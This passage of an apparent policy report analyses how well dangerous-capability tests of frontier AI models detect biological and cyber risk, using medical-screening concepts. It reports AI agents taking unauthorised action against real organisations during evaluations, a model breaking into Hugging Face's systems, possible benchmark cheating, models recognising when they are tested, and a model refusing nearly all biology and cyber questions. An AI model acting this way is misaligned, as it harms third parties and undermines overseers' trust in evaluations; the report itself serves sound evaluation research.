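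Price data support the same conclusion. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In its steepest example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These are the costs of running models, and training costs may fall more slowly. But even if the compute needed to train a given ability fell only threefold a year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take fewer than 10²⁵ after about two years. At 13-fold a year, that drop would take 11 months.

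Further training can also raise capability without a new base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and attributed every gain over GLM-5.2 to later training of the same base model. Under a rule that counted only the original training run, the two models would have counted the same. The FRONTIER Act helps by counting later fine-tuning too, but fine-tuning may raise capability a lot while adding little compute.

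Compute is still useful as a first filter because it covers models that nobody has tested yet. A better rule would also require the full test for any model that matches the general benchmark scores of a model already flagged as dangerous, whatever its training compute. Doctors similarly screen some younger people because of family history. Developers run general benchmarks anyway, so this check would cost little. They might hold scores down to avoid the full test, but low scores are bad for sales.

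### How long the lead time is

Doctors use the term "lead time" for the head start that screening gives them. For AI, much of the lead time is the period when only closed models have a dangerous capability, and their developers can still filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. That period ends when an open-weight model has the same capability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The institute also tested models on simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got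 as far in these simulations as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI probably overestimated the lag a little, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. Its simulated networks also lacked active defenders. AISI found the open-weight models much cheaper to run. One long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

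Other estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. For general ability, it found a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap isn't narrowing on every measure. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, which fits any of these figures. A regulator planning for cyber risk should probably assume four to seven months, because preparing too early is less harmful than preparing too late.

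If that lag holds, open-weight models will match Astra's cyber capabilities between January and April 2027. AISI warns against assuming that past lags will continue, because two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and open-weight developers may not be able to match them quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Once models that small have a dangerous capability, restricting access to large data centres would no longer stop people from using it.

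Infrequent tests would use up much of a four-month lead over open-weight models. If outsiders test every 120 days, as in the Massachusetts bill, and a new ability appears at a random time between tests, the next test would come 60 days later on average. That is half the lead time. The FRONTIER Act's six-month interval would use up about three quarters, and an annual test would on average come after an open-weight model already had the ability. Testing before release would preserve nearly all the lead time. If a law can't require that, tying outside tests to major releases would waste less time than a fixed schedule.

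### Records of harm

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would prevent almost all of the attacks it had seen.

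Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). That is about eight times as many a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure counts all reported breaches of this kind, whether or not the attackers used AI. One flaw in a widely used product can also lead to hundreds of reports, and publicity can make companies more willing to report. The rise is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much harm AI caused.

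The records also don't identify which models attackers used, so we don't know how many attacks screening would have prevented. The British warning suggests that screening closed flagship models would have missed some attacks, because some attackers used open models. Attack counts also leave out attacks that AI helped to stop. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. It did this partly with GLM-5.2, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes.

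These dates allow a rough guess at how long a cyber capability takes to lead to harm. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. The rise that the British agency reported began about six months later. That fits the estimated lag of open-weight models, but it is a single case and the timing may be a coincidence. The interval could shrink. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

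Some harm occurs during testing, so a screen that starts just before release is too late to prevent it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. AISI also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations.

In biology, CSIS describes laboratory results and remaining physical barriers, but no actual case of misuse. The absence of known attacks rules out frequent attacks, but is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Under the statistical "rule of three", when no events occur in a period, the true rate could still be as high as three per period, at 95% confidence. If nobody has used a language model to carry out a biological attack in the 19 months since Claude Opus 4 appeared in May 2025, the true rate could still be almost two attacks a year. This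 calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise an attack and learn that a model had helped.

Attacks could also be rare despite a high base rate of dangerous capabilities if safeguards work, few people want to cause harm, or the capabilities help attackers less than expected from the tests.

### How much testing developers already do

The largest American developers test their models a lot, though they have no general legal duty to let outsiders check that testing. Astra's card covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and in August, before the model's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself and also used outside testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that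 a version with fewer restrictions found a way past some DNA-order checks, though a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient. A developer that did no such testing would miss findings that are useful to DNA companies.

Testing is less consistent across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The institute's later *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests in detail. For example, Google's cyber tests ranged from undergraduate exercises to professional hacking challenges, and one model crossed an early-warning line without reaching the full threshold. The group of companies reporting such tests has since grown to include xAI, whose *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes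 assessments of cyber capability and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

AI companies' written safety commitments fall short of the best existing practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

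These scores measure promises, and a company may do more than it promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic appear to do on testing. But a company can stop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. A mandate could be useful even if it required no new tests, because it would make it harder for the leading companies to abandon their present practice.

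It could also give outsiders more to check. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, but had only the public evidence. It noted that the conclusion depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. An assessor with access to the transcripts and graders could judge whether that work was sound.

The largest gap is in open-weight models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework does not yet cover them, and AISI usually tests them after their developers have released the weights. So closed models, which developers can still withdraw after release, get the most testing beforehand. Earlier testing of open-weight models is possible. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before its weights were due to be released publicly at the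 end of the month. Requiring such tests for every leading open-weight model would add more than testing Astra again, provided the mandate could reach developers in China. American law might have to do that indirectly, through the companies that host the weights or sell access to the models.

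## Trials of whether a positive result means real danger

Nearly every recent flagship model from OpenAI and Anthropic counts as positive in biology at the lower thresholds, partly because these models answer difficult questions so well. The safeguards that follow a positive result inconvenience honest biologists, which is well justified if the positives are correct but has no benefit if most are false alarms. To find out whether the positives are correct, evaluators need a more accurate measure of danger than the screening test itself.

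### The missing reference standard

Medical researchers measure how often a test is wrong by giving the same people a slower, more reliable test, such as a biopsy, and counting the disagreements. Evaluators of AI models can't stage a real biological attack, so they use substitutes. The cheapest are sets of questions that a model answers alone. In simulated tasks, the model does part of the work on a computer. Trials with people test whether those with a model do better than those without one. Investigators can also watch what people do with a model once it is on sale, though by then any harm has begun.

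Each step up this ladder measures something closer to real harm, but costs more and covers fewer models. The largest public laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results came out almost six months after it ended. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns against treating a result from a low step as if it came from a higher one. For example, spotting an error planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help a person rescue a failed experiment.

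### What the question sets measure

The best-known question set in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio designed it around practical problems virologists face and left out explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Scores have risen since. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 57% for that model and 22% for experts.

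The experts' low score partly reflects the test's format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question comes with four to ten statements and that a respondent must identify all the correct ones. An expert who judged each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right only 21% of the time, if the errors were independent. Experts also had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague. The scores fairly compare how well experts and models answer these questions, but they don't show that virologists get four in five practical decisions wrong.

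The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a new model, Beam, among the highest scorers, but says the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Beam's developer ran only the 107 questions that need no images, which is a real limitation because so much in the field depends on visual observation.

Even the newest models look less impressive on simulated tasks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratories up to the point of a decision and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give. However, there were only 20 tasks, and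 the grading rewarded agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, which may not always have been the best one.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises the related concern that many existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the failed experiments and unclear images common in everyday lab work.

### Novices at a computer

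The early trials with people were small. Starting in summer 2023, the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks with or without AI models and found no significant difference, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published in 2024, found small and inconclusive gains.

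*Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven leading developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic and leaves out OpenAI's earlier study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that trials like this contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Those safeguards were a precaution, so they didn't require conclusive evidence, but about 20 people is a very small sample for judging a model.

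Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study with 57 biology novices and eight sets of computer-based tasks, giving participants up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models were from mid-2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, better than both the experts and the novices without AI, who scored 5%.

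Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between having AI and not having it, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A deeper problem is that the novices answered the same kinds of benchmark questions that evaluators put to the models. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, where a test forms part of the standard meant to check it. The study does show that people with no training can get good answers from a model, although they missed much of what the models could offer, since models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping. It can't show whether the answers would help with laboratory work.

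### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to answering whether a positive result means real danger. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus AI and 76 to use the internet alone.

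Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus, but involved a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

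Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who gives up early in a task also misses all its later steps.

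The researchers afterwards added a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

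### What the confidence interval excludes

The main result is too imprecise to show that AI doesn't help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 such novices would succeed with the internet alone, that interval covers anything from 16 to 173 successes with AI. Values near the middle of the interval fit the data better than values at the ends, but the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

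The trial does count strongly against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. By that measure, the trial is fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025.

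The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two participants can swing the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

By a standard approximation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI roughly triples a 6.6% success rate. Detecting a doubling would take about 250 people in each group, and detecting a 1.42-fold improvement would take about 1,200. A trial of an easier task would need fewer people. About 160 in each group would be enough to detect a difference like the one in growing cells, but someone who can keep cells alive would still have many steps left to make a weapon.

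A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the result would still apply only to the circumstances tested. Real attackers might have newer models, some training, a few accomplices or a year to spend on the work, and the calculation doesn't account for any of these.

### Newer models, tested on paper

Anthropic and Amazon have run trials with newer models, but participants only wrote plans. In 2026, Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise. *RSP Evaluations* reports that protocols in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The other trial used a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, from the same outside summary, reports that graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credibly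 executable.

Mythos Preview's apparently large improvement over Opus 4.6 may be partly due to chance. People using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, about one fewer than people using Opus 4.6. Unless Opus 4.6 really was worse than its predecessor at this work, a difference of that size can arise by chance. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's later assessment of Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run more of its evaluations with people.

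Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial of an unnamed model before its release. The 527 participants, who had limited relevant education, planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped write.

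The researchers then applied two checks, as a blood service follows a quick test with a confirmatory one. In the quick check, experts rated whether the model's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, and the model counted as positive if at least 10% were. It was positive in all four fields, with 19% of instructions meeting that standard in biology and 68% in the radiological field. The stricter check required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on some measure of plan quality, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised with it. Only the radiological field passed. In biology, where 139 people took part, the researchers found no material uplift.

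The stricter check can also be wrong. Nobody carried out the plans, so the check relied on experts' estimates of whether they would succeed. Requiring an improvement in both comparisons makes a real effect easier to miss. In the chemical field, the model came close to the threshold for the non-scientific parts of revised plans, but the field still counted as negative.

### False alarms or weak trials

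| Trial | Models | People and setting | Biology result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Summer 2023 | 15 teams writing attack plans | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 57 novices at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 novices in a laboratory | 0.79 times as likely to finish (0.24–2.62) |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | PhD-level biologists writing protocols | Fewer critical failures than with Opus 4.6, but no complete protocol |
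| Gupta and colleagues | Unnamed pre-release model (study published July 2026) | 139 novices writing attack plans | No material uplift |

None of these trials gave a 2026 model to novices in a laboratory, which leaves room for two readings of the evidence.

One possibility is that the question sets produce false alarms. Zhang et al. and Hong et al. tested the same generation of models on broadly similar people. The interval for computer tasks starts at 2.63, and the pooled interval for laboratory tasks ends at 2.62. The studies measured different things, so the near meeting of the intervals is a coincidence, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference between the results. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. A person can read a model's description of how to handle cells and still be unable to do it.

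The other interpretation is that the laboratory trial was too small, too short or too early to reveal a danger that exists now. The calculations above suggest that criticism of its size is fair, but the age of the models may matter more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks, assembling pieces of DNA.

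Only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished. Manual skill had looked like the bottleneck because the original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. The models had often given wrong advice about this choice, which takes no manual skill.

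If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift on this task. The effect on completion of the whole sequence is less clear, because that also depends on the other tasks.

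Even after the reanalysis, the question sets are still a poor test of the 2025 models. If a model scores very well on an exam but gives beginners bad advice, its score is still a false alarm about what beginners can do with it. But if bad advice caused much of the beginners' failure, a later model could advise them well enough to make the alarm true within a year, and the exam score might hardly change.

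Researchers could settle the argument about older models by randomly assigning people to use different model generations. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this design on a programming problem. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A laboratory trial could compare a mid-2025 model with a current one, and include a third group with only the internet so that the results could be compared with Active Site's. Until someone runs such a trial, the most reasonable position is that high question scores exaggerated what novices could do in a laboratory in 2025, and that the size of the exaggeration for current models is unknown.

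### The cyber evidence

Cyber evaluators have a better reference standard, at least for the ability itself. An attack program either takes over a computer or fails to, and evaluators can test it on an isolated copy of real software without harming anyone. It is harder to establish whether a model gives attackers much they didn't already have.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined this question for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations. The review separates finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three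 months ahead.

Some sceptics had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that they weren't necessarily wrong, because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. A regulator would therefore need to record which version of a model an evaluator had tested, much as a laboratory labels a blood sample.

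The gain in finding flaws is less certain. At 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

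The software library curl was a hard test because people and earlier AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. Mythos Preview found only one flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms, but few flaws remained to be found, and the maintainers considered the number of false alarms low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious. Researchers could measure these advantages properly by giving similar teams the same budget and randomly assigning each team an older or newer model.

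Early use of Mythos Preview was a misleading guide to its danger because Anthropic had restricted access to it, so few attackers could have used it in the first month. In May 2026, a month after the release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears were looking exaggerated. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described early users who still had to direct the models and check their work.

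Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Britain's agency then saw a marked rise in attacks in the autumn. A quiet month after a model's release is weak evidence that a positive screening result was a false alarm, just as a patient feeling well a month after a positive cancer test is weak evidence that the test was wrong.

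### How specific the tests are

To measure specificity, the share of harmless models that a test clears, researchers would have to run trials on models the test had cleared as well as models it had flagged. They have mostly run trials on the leading models of the day, which have scored well on biology questions since early 2025. Medical researchers call the distortion that comes from following up mostly positive results verification bias. Adding participants doesn't help much, because specificity is calculated across models. Active Site's trial of 153 participants provided a good deal of information about one generation of models, but it can't show how often a question set would wrongly flag the next twenty models.

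In biology, the answer also depends on the definition of "dangerous". If a dangerous model is one that makes a novice five times as likely to finish the laboratory work, the mid-2025 models were almost certainly not dangerous, and the Virology Capabilities Test gave a false alarm when it placed o3 above the experts. If any real improvement is enough, they probably were dangerous. If the standard is a doubling, the trial is inconclusive. So nobody can give a defensible percentage for the specificity of virology questions.

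The experts' score is a poor threshold. If every flagship model exceeds it, the test's specificity within that group is zero. A higher threshold might separate the models better, but researchers would need trials of several models to know where to set it.

Amazon's quick check has a similar record. It flagged four fields, and the stricter check confirmed one, which makes three false alarms and no correct clearances. Three cases are very few, and all involved the same model. A test that correctly cleared 63% of harmless cases would raise false alarms on all three about 5% of the time. At the higher biology thresholds, OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet declared any of their flagship models positive, so there are no known false alarms, but the same would be true of a test that cleared every model, including dangerous ones.

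In cybersecurity, evaluators can claim high specificity for the narrow finding that a model can exploit known flaws in a test environment, but they still have to check for cheating and faulty scoring. Epoch AI suspects that models may get credit on one benchmark for crashing a program through a different flaw from the one they were given, because the instructions don't clearly forbid it. Specificity is probably lower for the broader claim that a model threatens well-defended systems, since some tests switch off standard protections or have nobody defending the network. It isn't yet clear from the evidence how much of the progress in finding flaws comes from better models rather than bigger budgets.

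A regulator could therefore accept a working exploit that someone has reproduced as confirmation of a cyber capability. A high virology score justifies a trial with people, and perhaps a cheap safeguard while the trial runs, but it is not enough on its own to justify keeping a model off the market.

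## Experiments on capabilities that tests miss

A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, more computing time or a clearer prompt. Unlike the amount of virus in a blood sample, a model's score depends on how hard the testers try, so it normally shows the least that the model can do. OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations of Astra "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

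A test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches, falls when testers put in little effort. It also depends on which attacker the regulator has in mind. A test with a small computing budget may catch every model that would be dangerous in the hands of an amateur but miss several that a well-funded criminal group could make dangerous. Nobody can give the sensitivity of a capability evaluation as a percentage, because that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. Researchers have measured a narrower quantity called the elicitation gap, which is how much a model's score rises when testers put in more effort.

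### How far scores rise

GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a cybersecurity benchmark. In 2024, researchers on Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that no test can set an upper limit on what a model can do. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on some tasks.

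AISI has since measured the effect of the computing budget, which it counts in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, it expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person, in hours, for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks, with the usual budgets and with much larger ones. The first row below comes from AISI's summary and the others from McFadyen and colleagues.

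| Task | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks, leading models | 2.5 million | 50 million | Horizon up from about 2 hours to 14 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
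| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

AISI had earlier estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, the sevenfold gap means a small-budget test understates a model's capability by about 13 months of progress. AISI still uses the small budget for its trend figures because models with larger budgets succeed too often to calculate a horizon.

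The two software benchmarks show little gain partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a real exception, since all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

Extra computing power seems to help most when a model can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts added 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, whereas a novice growing cells may wait days for an ambiguous result. The elicitation gap from computing power alone is therefore probably smaller in biology than in cybersecurity, though nobody has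 measured it for laboratory work.

A gap of this kind can move a model across a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, which would be 5.4 in this example. If the threshold were 20%, the model would test negative unless evaluators allowed at least about 14 million tokens per attempt.

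Attackers can close this gap by using more tokens. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator. Testers can afford to close much of the gap too. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt at a short cyber task cost around $10, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Testing very long tasks is harder to afford, because AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens for a job that would take a person a week.

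Tests of Astra illustrate how much the set-up matters. The security company Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff gave the model up to 64 helper agents and many hours, and it broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It also took over a browser after 29 hours, then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, which had stronger protections. The targets differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but a regulator who had seen only Irregular's result would have had less reason to rate Astra Critical.

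### Testing the model or its safeguards

Evaluators can also miss an ability because the model refuses to use it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that a weaker model answered in its place on roughly 8% of tasks. Because both companies tested the public product, their results show little about what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the filters.

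A mandate should therefore give assessors a version without safeguards. This may matter more as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examined two open-weight families and found that the difference in dangerous ability between safeguarded and modified versions widened with model size. But removing refusals doesn't always reveal much. OpenAI's version of Astra without the usual refusals scored only slightly higher than the ordinary version on the bat coronavirus test (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly lower on a protein test.

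### How a model changes class after a clear result

A correct negative result can become wrong without anyone retraining the model. Project Naptime got better results from GPT-4 Turbo without changing the model itself. Cheaper computing has a similar effect, because a small gang may later be able to afford computing that only a large company could afford when the model was released. Further training can have a larger effect, as it did for GLM-5.3.

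Users can also combine a general model with specialized ones. OpenAI tried to account for this in one of Astra's biology tests by giving Astra access to several models built for proteins and genomes, and Astra still fell well short of the Critical threshold. The test used specialized models from mid-2026 and would need repeating when better ones appear.

These changes are the main argument for repeated testing. Evaluators could retest when a new elicitation method raises scores on other models, when the developer adds tools or fine-tuning, or when prices fall sharply, rather than relying only on a fixed interval such as the 120 days in the Massachusetts bill. For an open-weight model, evaluators can still use new results to warn the people who defend against its misuse.

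Retesting always comes after the change, so a regulator also needs a safety margin, with the alarm threshold set below the dangerous level. AISI's figures give an idea of its size. Suppose a model is dangerous once it can do eight hours of expert cyber work on 50 million tokens, but evaluators test it with 2.5 million. Because the time horizon differs sevenfold between those budgets, they should raise the alarm at about 69 minutes. New models also arrive between tests. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 1.8-fold in 120 days, and allowing for that growth as well would lower the threshold to about 38 minutes.

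One recent model in AISI's data had a time horizon of around 40 minutes on the small budget and 4 hours on the large one. The lower threshold would flag this model, although even its 4-hour horizon was only half the dangerous level. A margin improves sensitivity but causes more false alarms. Where bigger tests are cheap, they are a better way to improve sensitivity.

The right margin also depends on the attacker. Stelling and colleagues rate one developer's framework fairly highly for linking elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers, but they note that it doesn't specify the assumed level of resources. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the margin is wide enough. Open-weight models need the widest margin because attackers will have the same access as the testers and far more time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers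 should do elicitation testing on these models before release.

### Models that recognise a test

Many recent models can tell a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three large developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The writing style of the model in the real conversations also affected the scores.

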